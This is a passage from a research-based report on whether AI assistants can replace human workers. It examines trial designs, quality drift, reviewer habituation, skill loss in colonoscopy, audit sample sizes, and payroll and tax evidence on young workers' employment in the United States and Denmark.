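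Counting only finished projects comes closer to measuring substitution than scoring partial success does, because a client can't buy two-thirds of a project. But even with a success rate of 15.8%, an agency could not give up 15.8% of its freelancers unless it could tell in advance which projects the AI would get right.

### Which tasks favored AI

The job interviews and the debt calls were both loosely scripted phone conversations, and a list of occupational tasks might well describe them similarly. Yet the AI did better than people in one and worse in the other. Some of the difference is due to the four years of rapid technological progress between the two systems, and some is probably due to the nature of the work.

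An interviewer has to collect the same information from thousands of people, and the AI's consistency helped with that. Applicants also wanted the conversation to succeed, so the AI didn't have to persuade them. A person checked each result before it had consequences, which limited the harm from a bad interview. A debt collector, by contrast, has to persuade people to do something they would rather avoid. The call itself brings in the money, so a colleague can't improve on the AI's work except by calling again. According to the Chicago Booth article *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks current voice AI is likely to be best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

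Comparing results within one trial avoids differences in technology. At Alibaba, the same system in the same two weeks finished some chats in half the usual time but left others with customers whom staff struggled to win back. In Epoch's test, the same models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment or for picking up a style from examples. Because of this task heterogeneity, the average result of a replacement trial depends heavily on which tasks it includes.

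Companies choose the tasks for these trials, usually ones where they expect the AI to do well. Alibaba gave its agent only standardized problems, and the lender kept its AI permanently on the smallest debts. The results therefore can't be extended to the rest of the workload. If Alibaba had made 30% of its chats eligible instead of 5.8%, and the AI had still finished 35% of them alone, it would have closed about 10 chats in every 100 instead of two. But the added chats would have been less standardized, so the AI of 2024 would probably have finished a smaller share of them. A better model would raise that share, but measuring the increase would require a new trial on the wider set of chats.

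The same AI can also save very different amounts of work at two employers with different mixes of cases. If an assistant can finish 35% of standard questions and nothing else, it closes 21% of contacts at a company where 60% of questions are standard, but 3.5% at a company where 10% are.

### What a trial needs to support a headcount claim

These studies all leave out something that an employer would need to know before cutting posts.

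| Study | Work covered | Human effort measured | Outcomes followed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | All eligible applicants | Days until a decision, not recruiters' hours | One month in the job |
| Choi and colleagues, randomized experiment | A tenth of new debts above 300 yuan | Callers' salaries | One year |
| *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* | All of each worker's chats | Length of chats, not time spent supervising | Seven days |
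| Hong and colleagues | 11 selected tasks | None | Not followed |

A trial has to cover the whole caseload, including customers who refuse to talk to a machine, calls that break down, and cases that go to people from the start. If Alibaba had counted only the eligible chats, it would have found a 15% gain in speed and a sharp drop in ratings. Over the whole workload, chats were about 3% faster and ratings did not clearly change. An employer estimating how many posts it needs should use the 3% figure, because it covers all the work its staff are there to do.

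Supervision hours are harder to collect, but collecting them is possible. Alibaba's systems already logged how long each worker had each chat open. To count all the labor, an employer would add the time people spend reading transcripts and taking over conversations. It would need the same count for the comparison group, because people check one another's work too.

Trials have to track outcomes beyond the first contact, as the borrowers' later missed payments show. The length of tracking needed depends on how long problems take to surface, but the seven days used at Alibaba would have been too short for the lender.

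A smaller team might not keep the measured gain. Suppose Alibaba had treated the 3% cut in chat time as a cut in labor and removed three workers from a team of 100. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from workers giving more attention to the customers they still served themselves. With three fewer colleagues, each worker would have more chats open at once and less attention to give. The time saved on the chats that the AI handled equals the work of only about one person.

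## Whether quality holds up after the trial

Most trials end after a few weeks or months, but an employer that cuts jobs based on a trial expects the quality to last for years. Quality drift is the change in the quality of AI-supported work after it was first tested, and it can be an improvement or a decline. Changes in the AI, the staff or the customers can cause it, and a change in how the employer measures quality can look like drift or hide it.

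### Gains that fade and faults that stay

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history, and most adoptions fell between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison used difference-in-differences on monthly data up to August 2025.

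In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% on average, and the code's complexity, a score for how hard it is to follow, rose by 42%. Both stayed high. A company that ran a six-week pilot would have recorded most of the gain in output and little of the decline in quality.

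Complicated code slows later work, and He and colleagues estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added afterwards by about 65%. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, so they suspect that many developers also grew frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in projects where people kept updating their Cursor settings. Employees can't drop a tool as easily as volunteers can, and companies usually test code more thoroughly, so the pattern may be weaker in a business. The tools have also improved since 2025. The checker counts possible problems rather than failures that users experienced, and much of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code.

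### The mix of cases changes

Suppose 80% of the questions in a pilot are simple and the assistant gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 20% are complex and it gets 6% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 2%. If complex questions later make up 40% of the total, the overall rate rises to 3%, even though the assistant's error rate on each kind of question has not changed.

Employers often cause this shift themselves by starting the assistant on standardized questions, as Alibaba did in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, and then extending it to other questions.

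Staff can also look worse when they are left with the harder cases, as in the Chinese debt-collection experiment. An employer can avoid both mistakes by comparing error rates within each type of case.

### One correct answer and sixteen

Even within one type of case, a model can answer one version of a question correctly and fail on another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

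The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, scored 97.8% when asked each question once and 97.5% when asked the same question four times. Its score fell to 92.4% when it had to answer all four versions of a question correctly. Its remaining errors were mostly on particular questions that it got wrong nearly every time, so a pilot that repeated a fixed set of test questions would miss most of the other questions it gets wrong. In one group of four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, but models rarely failed on the other three.

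These figures probably overstate how often an office assistant would fail. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong while they were writing it, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues did not test whether the volunteers were consistent across versions.

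### The assistant changes

Companies keep adjusting an assistant after launch, and sometimes save money by limiting how much the model reasons before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues changed this setting from high to low on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 81% to 63%, and from 98% to 55% on mathematical and rule-following questions. The same kind of change lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by only 2.5 points, so an employer has to test a cheaper setting on its own model and tasks.

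The company's rules change too. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a system can pass its tests, work well and then become unacceptable because requirements or surroundings have changed. Managers may not realize that large refunds need a person's approval until an agent has paid one.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, measured changes in the quality of an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 on nine aspects, including interruptions, delays and sound quality. The firm made three updates in that time that affected the agent's behavior, but quality also changed between updates. Some of those changes could have come from settings that the firm didn't log, a different mix of applicants, or the vendor altering the model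 without changing its name.

Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, this unexplained movement could be as large as the biggest change that came with a logged update. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on a few sudden jumps, but it suggests a spring evaluation is a poor guide to an assistant's quality in the fall.

The agent improved over the period as a whole. Critical failures, mostly audio and video going out of sync, peaked at 6.3% of interviews and then fell to 2.5%. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical issues. The firm evaluated the agent throughout, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much the evaluations contributed to the improvement.

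### Reviewers check less

When a person approves the AI's work, the quality that customers receive depends on how carefully that person checks it. If 5% of the letters an AI drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 2% of the letters sent are wrong. If reviewers later catch only 40%, 3% are wrong, even though the AI has not changed. Reviewers probably check most carefully during a pilot, when the tool is new and managers are watching.

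Yu (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. They completed 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between each person's early and late reviews, the average approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The size of the submissions did not change, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

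Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Yu thinks habit under a growing workload is a better explanation, partly because submissions also waited much longer for a review. Approval rates can't show which explanation is right, because they don't measure how many faults passed review.

Workload probably matters, because scrutiny of human-written code has fallen too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026 reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detected AI use. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews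 that took place.

A better model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that quality can fall when workers sensibly save effort by checking less, and that improving the AI can lead them to check even less. In the example above, if the AI's error rate fell from 5% to 4% but reviewers then caught only a quarter of the errors, 3% of letters would still go out wrong.

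An employer can measure how carefully reviewers check an AI assistant's drafts by adding known errors and counting how many they find. If the labor saving depends on reviewers skimming, it will shrink when the employer asks them to read properly again.

### Staff lose practice

Staff who keep their jobs have to take over when the AI fails, so employers need to know whether they can still do the work without it. Colonoscopy is a good setting for measuring this, because clinics record how often each doctor finds growths that could become cancer, and AI tools now highlight suspected growths on the screen.

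*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that introduced an AI colonoscopy tool in late 2021. Doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

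Nobody randomized the clinics or the timing, so something else may have changed. Men have more adenomas, so the higher share of men among the later patients would have raised detection. But the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could have affected the result, and Zhou notes that it is unclear how the clinics chose which later patients went without AI.

A Norwegian trial tested the same question with a longer follow-up. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 doctors perform 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

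| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors performed no better or worse afterwards than at the start. Experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

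The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors fit anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, and the Polish figures fit a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points. A loss of three or four points would be consistent with both, so the evidence neither establishes a large loss of skill nor rules out a moderate one. Budzyń and colleagues have described their study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

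Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support staff kept some of their speed gains during outages, when their AI assistant stopped making suggestions. Staff who had used it for about a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement appeared only among staff who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. Because the measure was speed, the result doesn't show that staff solved more problems without the tool.

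The results may differ partly because some tools give people more to learn from. A support assistant proposes wording and solutions that a worker can remember and reuse, whereas a box around a growth on a screen shows where to look this time but gives little practice in searching. Experience may also matter. The support staff who gained most were new and had much to learn, while the Polish doctors averaged 28 years' experience and had more skill to lose. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

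Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if the clinic lets essential skills lapse. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. An office could do the same, but working without the assistant would use up some of the hours it saves. An employer that has already cut posts may find these periods hard to schedule, and will also have fewer people available when the system goes down.

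### Customers adapt

Some customers learn to avoid an assistant after using it. Suppose an assistant closes 500 of every 1,000 contacts without a person. If a fifth of those customers start asking for a person immediately after a few disappointing chats, staff will have 600 contacts instead of 500. Their workload will rise by 20% if the contacts are of similar length, even though the assistant has no new fault. Such changes in behavior can last. In the debt-collection experiment, borrowers whom the AI had called first kept paying late more often over the following year. Customers can also learn what the assistant does well and how to ask it more clearly.

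### The measure covers only some cases

Many companies judge quality by customer ratings, which cover only the customers who leave one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are satisfied and one in ten customers, satisfied or not, leaves a rating. The company receives 90 good ratings and 10 bad ones. Later, only 800 are satisfied, but half of the unhappy customers who would have left a rating give up before the form appears, so the company receives 80 good ratings and 10 bad ones. Its satisfaction score falls from 90% to 89%, while actual satisfaction falls from 90% to 80%.

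Complaints have a similar weakness, because customers can become more or less inclined to complain while the service stays the same. Zhang and Esposito therefore compared requests about interviews with requests about unrelated technical problems, which would also have changed if users had become more or less likely to contact support. Repeat contacts can be counted even for customers who leave no rating, and Ni and colleagues recommend looking at speed, ratings and repeat contacts together.

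Audits, in which a trained person checks a random sample of cases, don't rely on customers, but some auditors may be stricter than others. At micro1, the scores of two reviewers who rated the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 by which the agent improved over five months. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, the firm's average scores stopped rising even though the agent was getting better. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this only because both reviewers had scored the same batches. If an employer changes auditors between the pilot and the follow-up without having them score any of the same cases, it can't tell whether a drop in scores comes from a stricter auditor or a worse assistant.

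### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an assistant made errors in 2% of cases during its pilot, and the employer wants to know if the rate has since risen to 3%. That is half as many errors again, but small samples vary by chance, so it takes many cases to see the difference. The usual formula for the number of cases in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

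Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

At 100 audits a week, the employer needs 38 weeks of audits for the pilot and another 38 afterwards. If each audit takes ten minutes, the audits for each period take about 630 hours.

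A four-week pilot provides 400 audited cases. A 2% error rate would produce about eight errors in that sample, and a 3% rate about 12. An employer that compared the pilot with four weeks a year later would have only about one chance in seven of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. The error rate would have to reach nearly 6% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A manager who takes "no significant change" as proof that quality has held could therefore be missing an error rate almost three times the old one.

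The same problem affects the colonoscopy studies. By this formula, detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 examinations per period. The Norwegian team planned roughly that many for experienced and less experienced doctors combined, so its test within each group was weaker.

Thirty-eight weeks is also far longer than the five weeks after which Zhang and Esposito consider an evaluation out of date. By the time the employer has enough audits, the assistant may have changed several times, in which case the result will average over versions the employer no longer uses. Checking 3,800 cases in five weeks would take 760 audits a week.

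An employer can also check quality with fewer audits. If it has a fixed limit of 2% on the error rate and doesn't need to compare two periods, about 1,750 audits will show whether the rate has risen to 3%. If most errors occur in complex cases, it can audit only those. Detecting a rise from 6% to 9% there takes about 1,200 audits, though the employer would miss any decline in the simple cases. It can also track an outcome that software records for every case. A call center that takes 100 calls an hour will have 3,800 calls in 38 hours, so it can detect a small rise in repeat contacts within days, once customers have had time to call back.

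### A case where quality held

A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial provides some of the best evidence that AI can reduce human work without lowering quality. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their X-rays read either with AI support or by two readers, as is standard. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and readers using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

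The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, because finding more cancers at the first reading doesn't show that readers missed fewer of the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women when readers had AI support and 1.76 when they didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse. The share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

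The researchers measured quality by an outcome that could be known only after the day of the reading, and they compared it with what happened to similar women over the same period. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on deaths remains unknown. People also continued to read the X-rays, so the result supports reducing the readers' workload but not removing them.

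## What payroll and tax records show about workers

One company's figures don't show whether AI is reducing paid work more widely, so economists use payroll and tax records. These records cover millions of people and don't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI has done, but they don't show who uses it. Some researchers fill this gap by asking workers whether they use AI, while others use exposure scores, which are based only on a person's occupation. The two approaches give results that are hard to reconcile, especially for workers in their early twenties.

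### Chatbot users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of workers in Denmark to monthly tax records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The national statistics office, which can write to every resident's digital mailbox, invited 115,000 workers to answer questions about AI chatbots in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 completed each survey. The 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations that chatbots seemed most likely to affect: teachers, journalists, legal staff, accountants, financial advisers, software developers, office clerks, IT and customer support staff, and people working in marketing or human resources.

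By then 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and about 6% banned them. Among workers whose employer encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used a chatbot at work and 28% used one daily. Among workers whose employer did none of this, the shares were 41% and 7%.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, and those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both gaps already existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they reflect a selection effect. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences to test whether the gaps changed after that date, and found that they did not. The estimates for earnings and recorded hours center on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2%. The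 study would have detected a cut in the average user's week from 37 hours to 36, but could have missed a cut of half an hour. Results were no different for daily users or for people who reported saving more than an hour a day.

In the same comparison between workplaces, total hours worked at those that encouraged chatbots again stayed the same, to within 2%, relative to those that did not. The comparison is more convincing because similar employers had made different choices. Within an occupation, a firm's age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether it encouraged chatbot use.

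Users mostly filled the time they saved with more work. About 85% said they had moved it to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure (respondents could give more than one answer). About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17% where it did. Around 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35% checking AI output or compliance, and 26% fitting AI into the workplace.

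Chatbots also created work for people who did not use them. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A study that measured only users' workloads would miss this extra work.

The records did show one change. Between 2022 and December 2024, the time chatbot users worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more users had recently moved into that occupation. The link was strongest in IT support. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of these users to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped people enter unfamiliar jobs, or people new to an occupation may have used chatbots more because they had more questions.

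### What the Danish comparison could miss

Daily chatbot use was 18% where employers only encouraged it and 7% where they did nothing, a difference of 11 points. If each daily user needed 10% fewer hours and employers cut those hours, total hours at encouraging workplaces would fall by only about 1% more than elsewhere, and the study cannot rule out a difference that small. Comparing individual users with non-users avoids this dilution, but recorded hours for salaried staff usually follow the contract, so someone who finished early would still appear to have worked a full week.

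The survey could also miss people who had already lost their jobs, because it went to people working in the 11 occupations in June 2024. To account for this, Humlum and Vestergaard followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before chatbots arrived, including those who later left. Workers from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had lost no more hours than workers from other workplaces.

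Difference-in-differences can't detect an effect that reaches adopters and non-adopters equally. If all employers in an occupation hired less because they expected AI to do more of the work, and both groups went from 100 staff to 95, the method would show no effect. Economists call this problem the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard think it is small because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The steady share is good evidence against a large fall in total work, but weaker evidence about who does the work. The survey could not include people who had not been hired.

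AI also saved too little time for job losses to be easy to detect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses American surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026, in which workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, employment would have fallen by only about 2%.

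Meng and Chen then reworked two American studies that had found no clear effect on jobs. In one, workers saved about 0.36 hours for each hour they spent with AI, while the employment figures were consistent with job losses of up to 0.39 hours of work per hour of AI use. The study therefore could not rule out that all the saved time had become job losses. This calculation assumes that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's observed exposure, which nobody has confirmed. The Danish data are more informative. Meng and Chen estimate that if any losses fell only on young workers, they could equal up to about 35% of the time saved.

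### Young workers in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Erik Brynjolfsson also worked on the customer support study described earlier. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

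There were no widespread job losses in the sample. From November 2022 to June 2026, total employment rose by about 6%, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

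Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The pattern can reverse in occupations where AI can do little of the work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), which updates the ADP series every month, reports that employment of home health aides has grown most among the youngest workers.

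Young workers' employment weakened because firms hired fewer of them. Separation rates, which count everyone who leaves a firm for any reason, fell for young workers, by at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. The study is therefore not evidence that AI has been taking over the work of existing staff. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of Californian unemployment claims that suggests higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs. Payrolls also don't record output, so they can't show whether firms with fewer juniors got the same work done, which is necessary for substitution.

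Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where usage data show that people tend to hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mainly work on tasks with it. That difference would be harder to explain if AI had played no part in the decline.

### How the scores work

The ADP study's main exposure scores come from GPT-4, which rated every task in a government catalog of occupations. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three counted fully and four counted half, would score 0.5. The researchers then ranked occupations by score and divided them into fifths.

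In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, four AI models rated the same task descriptions, and the share of occupations rated as highly exposed ranged from 14% to 51%. When the researchers linked the ratings to local employment data, their conclusions could reverse depending on which model they used. A headline that a third of jobs are at risk may therefore depend on the choice of model.

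Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that many occupations change rank when researchers order them by actual use of AI, as Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab have shown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure, and with each one young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. The choice of measure therefore probably doesn't explain their result. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures share a bias. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared exposure measures and found that most rated well-paid jobs as more exposed. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations therefore largely means comparing office work with manual and care work, and anything else that has hurt young office workers since 2022 will look like an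 effect of AI.

### Other explanations for the decline

The researchers tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the percentage-point change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that were in the data from 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

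| Compared with occupations similar in | Relative change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates began rising just before ChatGPT appeared, but they explain almost none of the decline on this measure, and remote work explains little. Adjusting for education halves the decline, to 9 points. That result is difficult to interpret because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so exposure and education are nearly inseparable. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjusted figure is the better estimate. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to work, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.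 Among occupations with few graduates, young workers also did worse in the more exposed ones, which favors the AI explanation.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, so the decline is more than a return to normal.

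The decline is also much larger in ADP's records than in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in the American Community Survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey found young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. The Census Bureau revised the population figures behind the survey's 2024 weights, which may explain some of the difference. ADP's sample also has few very small firms, so young people who found work at new companies would be missing from it. The result is more reliable for young people in office-based industries than for young people in general.

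Comparing occupations within the same firm gives smaller falls, of about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the next fifth. These estimates also changed more than the others when the researchers improved their data processing.

Government records also show a decline, though its size differs from the one in ADP's records. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the US Census Bureau's data on workers and their employers. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

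*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also by Meng and Chen (2026), extends the same government data to the end of 2025. It compares young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with others. That measure fell about 16% for young workers in exposed industries. But it also fell 15% to 18% around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, long before language models, so young people in this kind of work seem to lose out whenever employers hire less. Exposed industries also cut older workers in those earlier periods, which they have not clearly done this time. Meng and Chen's separate analysis of a monthly household survey, with data to September 2026, gives a relative fall of 12% or 2%, depending on the method.

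### The dispute over young workers

Denmark has had a similar decline. People early in their careers made up about 8% of employment in the 11 occupations, and that share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The losses were in software development, customer support, legal work and marketing, among others. The decline was no larger at workplaces that took up chatbots than at others.

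The estimate is precise enough to limit how much chatbots could have contributed. The share fell at most a third of a percentage point more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged it, chatbots could explain at most about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the fall in the overall share, less than a quarter of the total. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that general economic conditions were responsible, or that employers froze hiring in anticipation of AI without yet using it much.

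The ADP study can't make this comparison because ADP's records are anonymized by firm. Its closest substitute is to group states by how much people there use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. That supports the AI explanation, but heavy-use states may also have more of the technology firms that overhired during the pandemic.

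Supporters of the AI explanation can reply that the Danish data end too soon, in December 2024, when most users had a chatbot that answered questions rather than an agent that could finish a task alone. The American gap has kept widening since then. According to Meng and Chen, a follow-up by the ADP researchers found that the decline within firms became statistically detectable only in 2024. An effect that was just emerging in the United States could easily have been too small to detect in Denmark.

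This reply is a strong argument about what may have happened since 2024, but it doesn't explain the decline Denmark had already seen. If chatbots caused that decline, it should have been larger where employers promoted them, unless AI affected hiring in some way other than through a company's own use. Later data could show a new effect from agents, but that wouldn't change what caused the earlier decline.

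Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several problems with studies that compare adopters with non-adopters. Firms may cut hiring before they adopt. They may adopt because they are growing, which would hide any jobs that AI removed. Competitors may lose business to adopters and cut their own staff, which would shrink or reverse the difference between the groups. Researchers may also measure adoption badly. The Danish study defines adoption by whether workers said their employer encouraged chatbots. A company that gave its senior developers a coding agent and stopped recruiting juniors, but had no general policy on chatbots, would count as a non-adopter.

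Denmark and the United States may also differ, though perhaps not by much in the period both studies cover. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Danish workers took up AI about as fast as Americans and that Danish employers can hire and fire almost as easily. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe, and between European countries, in surveys from 2025 and 2026. They link these differences partly to whether employers encourage use. Even if Danish and American adoption was similar in 2024, it may have diverged since.

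Evidence from elsewhere in Europe suggests other possible causes. Meng and Chen report that, in French records, employers hired fewer young people into permanent jobs exposed to AI but also ended fewer of their contracts. Swedish researchers point to rules that protect longer-serving staff, which would lead employers to cut back on young workers first, whatever the reason for the cuts.

The evidence so far suggests that young people in exposed occupations have had more trouble getting hired, and AI could account for anything from little of this to a substantial share. The Danish finding is strong evidence against chatbots being the main cause up to 2024, because it comes from the only study here that checked who was using them. Studies of hiring at American firms that adopted AI, which identify the adopters in other ways, have results closer to the ADP result than to the Danish one. Settling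 the question for 2025 and 2026 would require a survey like the Danish one, linked to newer records.

### Customer support jobs

Young people's employment in customer support has declined in both the United States and Denmark, and companies such as Klarna have reported that assistants handle much of the work. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in support staffing at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

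That result does not rule out an effect. Estimates for one occupation are less precise than those for all 11 together. The study also measured whether staff used chatbots, not whether an assistant answered customers in their place. A company could replace support staff with such an assistant without encouraging anyone to use a chatbot.

A count of call-center jobs can't isolate the effect of AI, because companies in rich countries can move calls to cheaper ones. If an American bank closed a center with 1,000 staff and a contractor in Manila hired 1,000 people to take the same calls, American jobs would fall and Philippine jobs would rise without any AI. The move would not change a worldwide count, but that count could still fall for other reasons, such as weaker demand or apps that let customers do things for themselves.

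The number of jobs in an industry can rise even if AI assistants replace some of its workers. If a country's call centers gained 1,000 jobs from abroad and lost 400 to assistants, total employment would still grow by 600.

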